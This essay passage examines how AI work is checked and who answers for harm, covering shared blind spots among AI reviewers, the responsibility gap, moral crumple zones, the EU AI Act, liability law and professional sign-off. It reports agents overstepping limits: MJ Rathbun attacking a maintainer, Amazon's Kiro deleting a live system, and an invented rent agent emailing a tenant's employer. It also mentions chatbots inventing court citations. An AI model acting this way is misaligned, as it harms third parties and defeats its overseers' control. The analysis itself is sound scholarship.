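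The best model's score of 60% may overstate its ability. Guessing would score 50% on average, and with 92 pairs the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the result is only just distinguishable from guessing. It was also the highest of several noisy scores, which tends to be a lucky one. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) reports a November rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

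Informed people match the experts' labels only about three times in four, so the labels are uncertain too, and a model that disagrees with one is sometimes right. A better test would compare the results after researchers had carried out both proposals in each pair, but that would take years.

Models of the same generation prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so ability in one kind of work evidently doesn't guarantee judgment in another. Training is a plausible reason. Ding and colleagues describe how developers train models to write proofs by having a proof assistant accept or reject each attempt. There is no comparable check on whether a model has picked the better research proposal.

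### Shared blind spots

An AI reviewer may accept a wrong answer for the same reasons another model gave it, especially if the two learned from similar text. In Project Vend, the AI manager ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses. Ding and colleagues cite a similar result for ChemCrow, a chemistry agent built on GPT-4. When GPT-4 graded the agent's work, it could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones.

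Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how much the errors of more than 350 models overlap. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies. All of these models are now old, and whether the pattern holds for current ones is an open question.

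A short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a share b of the author's errors is invisible to every available checker, and each checker independently misses 20% of the rest. After n checkers, the share of errors that remains is

b + (1 − b) × 0.2ⁿ

| Checkers | Errors remaining if no blind spots are shared (b = 0) | Errors remaining if 30% of errors are invisible to all (b = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
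| 1 | 20% | 44% |
| 2 | 4% | 33% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 30% |

In the right-hand column, adding more checkers of the same kind soon stops helping. Five AI reviewers still miss nearly a third of the errors, so a team that sees all five approve a change might wrongly believe that they caught almost every error.

Defenders of AI review reply that b is not fixed. The analyst Paul Nashawaty, whom Kerner quotes, would not let the agent that wrote the code be its final validator. He recommends combining independent AI review with automated tests, security scans and, where the risk calls for it, human review. Using another company's model should lower b, though figures from Kim and colleagues suggest by less than one might hope. Human programmers' mistakes also overlap. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program through a million test cases, and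 the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

A test can show that a program crashes, regardless of how any model judges the program. Tests lose much of this advantage over opinions when the same agent writes both the code and the tests. If the agent has misunderstood the task, it will probably build the misunderstanding into both.

Another remedy is to keep information from the checker. In *EconCSLib*, an AI model translates each Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the original paper, and a person then compares the translation with the original. A model that had seen the paper might have described what the statement ought to mean rather than what it does mean. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes a tool in which ordinary software finds a few Lean statements that might correspond to a claim in the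 paper, and a language model judges only whether one of them does. Both methods still depend on a model for part of the check, but they give it less chance to repeat the author's mistake.

Data from outside the model can reveal errors that models share, if somebody interprets the data correctly. Researchers reported that A-Lab, an automated laboratory, had made dozens of new inorganic compounds, but other scientists later disputed how it had identified them. Lean's kernel almost completely avoids models' shared blind spots when it checks the steps of a proof, because it only applies rules and isn't trained on text.

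### Work that nobody needs to read

Ding and colleagues rank ways of checking research, with formal verifiers at the top, followed by executable tests and physical experiments. Human judgment shares the lowest band with weak signals and the opinion of another model. Nine of the systems they studied ran the whole research cycle without a person, and only one of those had its results checked against the outside world as it ran. That system predates agents built on large language models.

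For some kinds of work, software can check each item while people settle a few general questions beforehand.

| Work | What can check each item | What people have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs of statements that use trusted definitions | A proof assistant and a second kernel | What the statement means, whether it matters, who deserves credit |
| Algorithms and constructions whose answers are easy to test | A program that tests every candidate | Whether the test measures the right thing |
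| Small, reversible code changes in a well-tested project | Tests, a review by a different model and a record of later defects | Which changes count as low risk |
| Routine actions by a coding agent | A classifier with known error rates | Which actions are too serious to leave to it |

Two Google DeepMind systems belong in the second row. AlphaTensor, which searched for faster ways to multiply matrices, accepted only algebraically valid answers, and FunSearch ran each program its language model proposed and scored the result. The checkers in the last two rows are less secure than those in the first two because they let some errors through, so they suit work in which somebody can easily undo a mistake.

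Research proposals, the design of a large program and formal definitions of new ideas do not fit in the table yet. However, people may need to read the definitions only once. In November, the formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. If experts read those lines and agree that they state the conjecture correctly, Lean can check any number of attempted proofs against them.

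## Who is responsible for what nobody told the AI to do?

An agent can do harm that no person chose, as probably happened when MJ Rathbun attacked the matplotlib maintainer. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone deserves blame for such harm. Blame is narrower than accountability, because it implies that the person did something wrong.

### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) explains the simple rule people used to follow when assigning blame for machines. The manual tells the operator what a machine will do, so an operator who follows it is responsible for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, a person who burns down their house with a candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. Society bears the loss when an accident is nobody's fault, such as when a Mars rover falls into a hole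 while a technician is steering it through a sandstorm with a 20-minute signal delay.

Matthias argues that this rule fails for machines that learn while in use, because no manual can list what they will do. He imagines a version of Sony's robot dog AIBO that adjusts its own walk, learns to gallop because this saves battery power, and runs into a child. The manufacturer did not program the gallop, and the parents only switched on a toy. Engineers cannot remove all such errors in advance, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some.

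Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, considers a case in which an autonomous aircraft, fully aware of the situation, bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Its programmers may have warned the buyers that this could happen, and blaming them for the machine's own choices would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commander ordered the mission but did not choose the target. Punishing the aircraft would make sense only if it could suffer.

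The two papers share an argument:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they could foresee it and had control over it.
2. Learning machines sometimes do harm that no person could foresee or control.
3. The machine itself cannot deserve blame.
4. So nobody deserves blame for some of the harm that machines do.

Matthias thinks society cannot do without autonomous machines, so morality and law will have to adapt. Sparrow thinks armies should not use them, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death.

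The argument depends mostly on Step 1, which is ambiguous. Nobody could foresee that the dog would gallop into this child on this afternoon, but anyone who lets a fast robot loose near a toddler can foresee a collision. "Control" might likewise mean steering the machine at the time or deciding whether to switch it on. The gap is wide if blame requires foresight and control of the particular act, but much narrower if it requires only foresight of the kind of harm and control over the decision to use the machine. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without properly warning buyers of the dangers. He calls this "a different point", but much of the later debate is about whether it is different.

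Matthias and Sparrow both consider whether a human check would solve the problem. Matthias dismisses the idea of having an expert confirm each result from a machine that diagnoses lung cancer, because the machine is meant for places without experts. He dismissed this too quickly, since many doctors now use AI alongside their own judgment. Sparrow accepts that human approval of each strike would work for a while, but he expects armies to drop it because combat is getting faster and an enemy can jam the link to the human. He also asks whether a pilot is responsible for firing at a target that an AI system wrongly marked as hostile.

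### Blame for taking the risk

One reply traces blame back to the decision to use the machine. Johnson and Verdicchio rejected the gap on this basis, and *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, develops the reply with an example. A driver with epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control at that moment but is still responsible, according to the chapter, because they knew a seizure was possible, weighed the risk and chose to drive. The chapter puts a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon in the same position. The commander cannot know which mistake the weapon will make but does know what kinds are possible.

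The example is persuasive partly because the driver seems reckless. If a doctor had cleared the driver after five years without a seizure, most people would blame the driver much less. A surgeon who warns a patient of a 1% risk of death and then operates well has done nothing wrong if the patient dies. So someone who knowingly takes a risk is to blame only if they had good reason not to take it or failed to take proper precautions. This version of the reply covers careless operators but leaves no one to blame when everyone acted reasonably.

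The chapter accepts that a gap in responsibility may also remain when nobody could have foreseen the consequences. This is more likely with a general-purpose agent than with a single-purpose machine, but the operator has a weaker defence if they gave the agent its tools without considering what it might do with them.

Sparrow and the chapter draw opposite lessons from child soldiers. Sparrow says a child soldier makes choices that the commander does not control, yet is too young to bear full responsibility, so no one can properly be blamed for a killing. The chapter says most people would blame the officer who sent the child. They probably would, but sending a child to fight is wrong even if the child never fires a shot. The case is therefore weak evidence that someone who uses a machine for a legitimate purpose deserves blame for everything it does.

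### Sharing the blame or accepting it in advance

In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke replies to Sparrow that it is a mistake to look for one culprit, because the military chain of command already distributes responsibility among many people. On this view, if a general approved the weapon for cities and a more junior officer ignored a warning about it, each deserves some blame.

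Philosophers disagree about whether the shares of responsibility add up to enough to account for the harm, even in a case without AI. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member was asleep when he should have closed the doors, nobody checked them, and the ship's design made the danger worse. According to the handbook chapter, several people were each partly to blame, and the only difficulty is working out how much. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) follows the philosopher Philip Pettit in finding a shortfall, because the individual failings seem too small for a disaster on that scale. The chapter's reading seems right but incomplete, because small failings can together cause a large harm without any one of them being a serious wrong.

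Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose a "blank check", in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does. This would meet part of Sparrow's concern about fairness to officers, because the officer would have volunteered, and it would give victims' families someone to question. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make a person guilty. A father who promises to pay for any window his daughter breaks owes the neighbour money, even though he didn't break the window himself. The blank check therefore gives a clearer basis for holding the officer accountable than for saying the officer deserves blame.

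The handbook chapter also argues that a responsibility gap might do little harm, though it does not claim that gaps would never matter. Blame helps prevent similar harm, but a programmer may be able to do that by fixing the system. Blame also affirms the victim's worth, but a funeral can do that too. The argument about prevention is strongest when somebody already wants to fix the fault, and a company that loses nothing when its agent harms strangers may not want to. Sparrow thinks the relatives of someone killed in war are also entitled to know who was responsible and why, which they would not learn from a funeral.

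### Could the machine deserve the blame?

List challenges step 3, that a machine cannot deserve blame. He starts from organisations. People often treat a company as an agent with goals of its own and blame it for things that none of its members fully intended. In his view, an entity is fit to bear responsibility if it meets three conditions:

- It can judge whether its choices are right or wrong and act on those judgments.
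- It has, or can reasonably get, the information it needs to judge them.
- It has control over which option it takes.

Well-run companies can meet these conditions, and List sees no reason in principle why an AI system could not, though in 2021 he did not think existing systems met them. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to bear responsibility or its legal representatives take it on in full. Money or insurance might have to back the arrangement.

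Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, argue that companies and AI systems differ too much for corporate responsibility to serve as a model for AI responsibility. One difference is that a company has human members who can understand a moral complaint. List acknowledges this but replies that software might achieve the same understanding by other means. *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, argues that a group of people and AI systems is culpable for an act only if people played a suitable part in bringing it about.

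*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a direct reply to List, objects that requiring AI to be "moral" is too demanding, given the technical difficulties and the other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that transferring liability can fill a gap only by relying on principles of group responsibility that are already independently justified.

Today's language models can discuss right and wrong fluently, so List's first condition seems closer to being met than it did in 2021. But blaming a machine still seems to achieve little. A fine hurts a company because it has money and people who care about losing it. MJ Rathbun published an apology, but it had no savings to lose, and nobody has shown that such an agent can suffer. Blaming the agent could also let the people behind it avoid answering questions, which List wants regulation to prevent.

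### When blame lands on the nearest person

Matthias and Sparrow worry that nobody will deserve the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studies accidents in which people blamed someone anyway. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

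One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly manually. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the wings lost lift. The stall warning stopped once the angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading. When a pilot did lower the nose, the warning started again, as if he had made a mistake. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

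American headlines focused on the pilots, who had made a fatal mistake. But Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had started to replace them on other aircraft. Elish also blames the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed under the rules.

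Elish's finding is compatible with the responsibility gap, because people can get blame in a crumple zone even when they don't deserve it. Sparrow also warned that armies might blame commanders for things they could not control. Elish chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so they cannot show how often people are blamed in this way. She includes a counterexample from the 1980s, when a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses and its manufacturer got the blame. The overdoses had come to light slowly, and the technicians had no way to tell that the machine was malfunctioning. She expects crumple zones mostly after sudden, highly publicised accidents.

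In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) apply the idea to an outage at Amazon in December 2025. By their account, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was supposed to fix a defect but deleted and rebuilt a live system instead. The outage lasted 13 hours and affected customers in mainland China. Amazon called it user error because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Medsker and Virmani reply that the engineer could not have interrupted the agent in time. That is a good defence of the engineer's supervision, but it does not cover the permissions, which somebody chose before the agent started. Some blame may be fair if the engineer chose them, but if the company did, the engineer looks much more like a crumple zone.

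### How much the person can change

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to tell how much control a person had. It uses an idea from the theory of computation called an oracle machine, which is a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question and carry on with the answer. Here the outside source is a person. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different results, and stopping the machine does not count as a result.

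| Arrangement | What the person can do | Journey planner | What it means for blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Let the machine finish or stop it | Accept or reject one route | The person's part is clear but small |
| Endpoint action | Answer one real query at the end | Choose among several routes | The person's choice is clear, but they may not know how the options arose |
| Involved interaction | Answer several real queries along the way | Help decide the timing, the stops and the kind of route | The person has more influence, but it is hard to tell which answer led to the harm |

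By this test, an approval button that can only halt a machine is trivial monitoring, even if the company advertises a "human in the loop". If a coding agent tries another method after a refusal, the refusal has changed the result and counts as a real query. The test measures the power a person has, not how they use it, so a developer who approves 50 such requests without reading them is still formally in an involved interaction.

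Chiodo and colleagues conclude that there is an unavoidable trade-off, in which more questions make a machine's work easier to explain but harder to attribute to anyone. The trade-off may be less strict for software agents, because an investigator with a full record could rerun an agent many times from a particular question, with a different answer, and see whether the harm still happened.

They use the classification to analyse a crash in Arizona in March 2018, in which one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. They class the safety driver's role as trivial monitoring because she could take over from the software but could not change how it made decisions. She had had nothing to do for 19 minutes. The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before it. She had been looking down, allegedly at her phone. Prosecutors charged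 her but not Uber.

Chiodo and colleagues argue that the person should not be a scapegoat in any of the three arrangements. That is fair to the driver, whose job demanded constant attention but gave her nothing to do. But "trivial" describes her effect on the computation, and the power to stop a car can matter a great deal morally. A driver watching the road might have braked in time, so she could deserve some blame and still have received far too much of it.

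### Meaningful human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have long demanded "meaningful human control", often without saying exactly what it means. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it.

- **Tracking:** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
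- **Tracing:** At least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly blame them for its effects.

Neither condition requires constant supervision. A well-designed system could meet both while its operator sleeps, and having a person press "approve" all day would not guarantee that a system meets either.

Uber's car failed the tracking condition. Its designers wanted it to avoid people, but they had not built its software to recognise pedestrians who crossed the road outside marked crossings. For about four seconds, the software switched between classifying the woman in the road as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". The tracing condition is harder to judge. The driver probably knew that people would blame her for a crash but may not have known about this weakness. Some engineers may have known about the weakness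 without expecting any blame. Tracing requires one person to have both kinds of understanding, so a company can fail the condition even if its staff collectively have the necessary knowledge.

### One email and four people

An invented case shows how these accounts apply to the people who set up an agent, pay for it, supervise it and review its work. A lettings company uses an agent to remind tenants about overdue rent. Marta sets it up with a browser and an email account and tells it to "use every contact route you can find". She tests it on 50 made-up tenants. Graham, the owner, pays the bill and knows only that the agent sends reminders. Yusuf sees each email for five seconds before it goes out and can stop it, but the agent often sends 30 at once. Lena reads the agent's log on Fridays.

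One Tuesday, the agent finds out where a tenant works and emails her manager about the debt. The tenant loses her job. On Friday, Lena sees "employer contacted" in the log and signs it off. The following week, the agent writes to three more employers.

Marta is the most to blame. She did not choose the email, but her instruction could easily have led to something like it, and her test could not have revealed the problem because made-up tenants have no employers to find. If she had restricted the agent to the tenants' own addresses, she would have a much better defence. Setting up an agent makes a person blameworthy only if they ignored a danger they should have seen.

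Graham could have stopped the agent because he was paying for it, but he had no particular reason to. As the owner, he should explain what happened and put it right. He would also deserve blame if Marta had asked for money to test the agent properly and he had refused.

Yusuf could not have read 30 emails in five seconds, so his stop button gave him very little control. He would deserve blame if he had noticed an earlier email to an employer and said nothing, or if the emails had come slowly and he had ignored them. Lena could not have prevented the first email, because the agent had sent it three days before she read the log. But she knew about it before the agent sent the other three and could have raised the alarm, so of the four people, she has the clearest responsibility for those three emails.

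The accounts disagree most about the first email.

| Account | Who is to blame for the first email? |
|---|---|
| Matthias | Nobody, if Marta could not have predicted or controlled it |
| *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* | Marta, because she should have foreseen this kind of harm |
| Champagne and Tonkens | Anyone who had agreed in advance to answer for the agent, but nobody had |
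| List | Marta and perhaps Graham, with any shortfall falling on the company |
| Elish | Yusuf may get the blame, but he does not deserve most of it |

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions for meaningful human control apply to the whole arrangement. The agent failed the tracking condition because it took no account of the tenant's privacy. Marta may satisfy the tracing condition if she understood what the agent could do with a browser. The company could therefore have someone to blame and still lack that control.

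The question is harder when everybody is careful. Suppose Marta tells the agent to write only to tenants, tests it on past cases and gives Yusuf time to read every email. The agent writes to a tenant's own address, but the tenant's manager happens to read that inbox. List uses a definition by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, under which a responsibility gap exists only if a person who did the same thing would have been responsible. A human rent collector could have sent this email in good faith and would not have been responsible for the result, so it was an accident and there is no gap.

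Suppose the agent breaks Marta's rule and writes to the manager to put pressure on the tenant while Yusuf is dealing with a fire alarm. A human collector who did that would deserve blame. Whether Marta deserves blame for the agent's behaviour depends on how surprising it was. Tang and colleagues found that developers' most common objection to coding agents was that they broke explicit instructions. An operator who knows this has reason to block outside addresses rather than rely on an instruction alone. If Marta had blocked them and the agent had found a way around the block that no competent person would have expected, there would be a real gap in responsibility, because none of the four would have done anything wrong. The company would still owe the tenant an explanation and help.

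## What do laws and professional rules demand of the people behind AI work?

The tenant in the lettings case lost her job because of an email that no person chose to send. She will probably care more about who will compensate her than about how to divide the blame among four employees. Lawmakers have two main ways to deal with such cases. They can require a person to check an AI system's work, which may prevent the harm. Or they can impose liability, a legal duty to pay or be punished for harm, whether or not anyone checked the work. Under a liability law, a company can decide for itself how much checking is worth the money.

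### The human check in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, spells out what a human check should involve. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include software for sorting job applicants and for assessing whether people can repay a loan, as well as safety components of some products. The provider, which is the Act's word for the developer, must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

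- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it safely to a halt

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

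An override button doesn't help if nobody at the deploying company has time to press it, so Article 26 puts duties on the deployer. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend it and report the problem if the system seems dangerous, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

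Yusuf's case shows why "support" should include time. He had the authority to stop the lettings agent's emails, but five seconds was not enough to read each one. A regulator could reasonably interpret support to include time, but Article 26 sets no minimum time per case, and neither article specifies what share of errors an overseer should catch. A deployer with trained staff, a working stop button and complete logs could still miss half of the system's mistakes.

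The oversight duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. It came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain both articles. The new date for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, is 2 December 2027. For systems built into products it is 2 August 2028, as the trade body Leaseurope reports. So in December 2026 neither article binds anyone. Even after those dates, neither would cover the lettings agent or MJ Rathbun, because chasing rent and fixing open-source code are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

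Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation has given people a right not to face decisions based solely on automated processing if the effects are legal or similarly serious. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or made with the person's explicit consent, but in those cases the company must still let the person ask for human intervention and contest the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely strongly on the score. A lender therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee announce the result.

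### Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some banned fully automated decisions, some required that an official be free to overrule the algorithm, and some called for "meaningful" human involvement. All of them relied on people's ability to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes. Green reviewed the evidence and concluded that people mostly can't do this reliably.

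Green also argues that human oversight policies make matters worse. An agency that wants to use a flawed or controversial system can point to the official who makes the final decision, and the system looks safe enough to adopt. If it causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that official, who becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Green would shift the burden to the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works before adopting it. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

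Article 14 of the AI Act names automation bias, but being aware of the bias is a weak defence against it. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had been trained in AI and still did worse with faulty advice, and a warning made no visible difference in the European Commission's own hiring experiment.

A better reply comes from Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who point out in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that correcting errors is only one reason to put a person into an automated process. A person can also give reasons for a decision, treat the people affected with dignity, slow the process down or be held accountable. An official who hears appeals against benefit cuts may be worth having even if she finds few mistakes. Crootof and her colleagues agree with Green that lawmakers often add a human without working out what the human is for, and a person chosen for one of these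 jobs may be bad at another.

Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, would keep human overseers but design the institution around distrust of them. His 2023 article on the AI Act proposes measures such as limited terms, collective decisions and outside scrutiny of the overseers' work. His position is quite close to Green's, because both want somebody to check whether the oversight works.

The experiments on finished AI work support Green's claim about human ability, at least for reviewers who have a few minutes and no independent answer to compare against. His claim that mandates legitimise bad systems rests more on argument and examples. To measure the effect, a researcher would have to compare what similar agencies buy with and without a mandate. His remedy is also difficult in practice, because an agency may be unable to show that oversight works until it has run the system for a while.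 A limited trial with planted errors would solve this problem.

### Removing an excuse

Several American lawmakers have focused on who pays when AI causes harm. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added a section to the state's Civil Code that covers lawsuits against defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm. These defendants may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Baker Botts, a law firm, describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted".

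California's AB 316 creates no new right to compensation. In an ordinary negligence case, a claimant still has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. The law also expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

Under AB 316, a defendant can't argue that the agent acted by itself, but can argue that nobody could have foreseen what it did, even though both might be true of the same event. Unforeseeability is essentially the first step of the responsibility-gap argument, which ties blame to foresight and control, so that argument remains available in court. It will become harder to use, though. When the agent MJ Rathbun attacked Scott Shambaugh in February 2026, its operator could have said that no agent had done such a thing before. That defence is no longer open to an operator who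 leaves an agent with a blog and a combative personality file.

The Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* had a similar result without any special law. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. According to the chatbot on Air Canada's website, a customer who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days, but the same answer linked to a page with the opposite policy. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36 in total, and the airline refused the refund.

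In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that "in effect" this treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". People often retell the case as if the airline itself had claimed that the chatbot was a separate legal person. Rivers held that the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website.

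Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which required a duty of care, a misleading statement, a lack of reasonable care by Air Canada, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. Rivers found a lack of care on little evidence, mainly that the chatbot contradicted the website and that the airline could not say why customers should trust one over the other. The airline also mentioned contract terms that it never produced. It had to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

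A company with good lawyers and detailed test records might have done better. The case was decided by a small-claims tribunal whose decisions don't bind other courts, and the Canadian lawyer Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls it an incremental step from earlier law about pre-programmed tools. Still, the case shows how ordinary the legal question can be. Nobody at Air Canada had read the chatbot's answer before Moffatt did, and that didn't protect the airline.

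### Liability without fault

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does not require proof of carelessness. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Products sold earlier stay under rules from 1985, unless somebody later modifies them substantially. The new directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and programs that run in the cloud. It exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity.

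The claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges deciding this must consider, among other things, any ability the product has to keep learning after its release. Matthias's galloping robot dog would fairly clearly be defective under this test, since people are entitled to expect that a toy won't learn to knock children over.

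Most claimants would be unable to prove a defect inside an AI model on their own, so the directive helps them. If a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can contest these presumptions. It can also generally escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

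| | Must the claimant prove carelessness? | What else must the claimant prove? | What can the defendant still argue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence in California, with AB 316 | Yes | Causation and loss | The harm was unforeseeable, or others share the fault |
| *Moffatt* | Yes | A duty of care, a misleading statement, reasonable reliance and loss | Contract terms, if the company produces them |
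| EU Product Liability Directive | No | A defect, a type of damage the directive covers and a causal link | Nobody could have discovered the defect at the time |

The directive's biggest limit is the type of damage it covers. It applies to death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, but excludes property and data used only for professional purposes. It does not cover purely financial loss, so Moffatt's airfare and the tenant's lost wages would not count. The damage to Shambaugh's reputation would not count either. A developer that never released a system also has a defence, so the directive may not cover harm during internal testing.

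The European Commission proposed a second directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after recent incidents with agents, including some during testing. For now, most people in Europe who suffer financial harm from an AI agent have to rely on national law.

### Work that a named person signs

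In some professions, a named person checks and signs the work, and can be punished if it is wrong. Courts have had many opportunities to see how well this works with AI.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the New York lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a passenger's claim against an airline, and the chatbot invented several court decisions. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filings. LoDuca had done none of the research and trusted Schwartz, with whom he had worked for more than 25 years. Judge Kevin Castel fined both lawyers and their firm $5,000 between them. He wrote that lawyers may use reliable AI tools but must make sure their filings are accurate.

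The fine drew worldwide publicity, yet the practice spread. By the end of 2025, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin held more than 500 decisions involving AI-invented material. This is not a count of sanctioned lawyers, because many of the decisions concern people who represented themselves and not all led to a penalty. It also leaves out inventions that nobody noticed. The threat of a penalty and a required signature evidently did not make everyone check the cases they cited.

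Judges have responded by holding more senior lawyers responsible. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a partner at the American firm Butler Snow added ChatGPT's citations to two court filings without verifying them. Judge Anna Manasco decided that fines were not deterring anyone. She publicly reprimanded three of the firm's lawyers, including a practice group leader who had not checked the citations, and removed them from the case.

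England's High Court addressed the duties of senior lawyers in *Ayinde* (2025). In one of the two cases it considered, a client had used AI to do legal research, and his solicitor relied on the research without checking it. Of 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist. The court said that managing partners and heads of chambers must take practical steps to ensure that their colleagues understand their duties when they use AI, and that it expects to ask in future cases whether they did. This brings the duty closer to Article 26 of the AI Act, because it applies to the people who decide how much time and training reviewers get.

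Under the UK's Companies Act 2006, the senior auditor signs the audit report in their own name on behalf of the firm. Being named does not expose them to any extra civil liability. Regulators therefore know whom to question, but anyone who lost money would still mainly pursue the firm. An audit firm can use AI to test a million transactions, but it can't name the AI as the person responsible for its opinion.

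In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot that lets an AI system renew some prescriptions for long-term conditions without a doctor's approval. The system, made by the company Doctronic, covers about 190 common drugs and excludes controlled ones. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the system can renew prescriptions in that class on its own. It refers uncertain cases to a doctor. Doctronic took out malpractice insurance that covers the system.

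Utah thus removed the routine human check but kept someone financially liable. Renewals are a sensible place to start, because a doctor has already made the original decision. But even if doctors found no serious mistakes in the 250 reviews for a class, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%, or 120 in every 10,000 renewals. The pilot would be more informative if doctors kept reviewing a random sample afterwards.

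Scientific journals link authorship to responsibility most explicitly. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors requires an author to have made a substantial contribution, helped to draft or revise the paper, approved the final version and agreed to be accountable for the work. In 2023 it added that journals should not list chatbots as authors, because chatbots can't be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals in many fields, took the same position that year.

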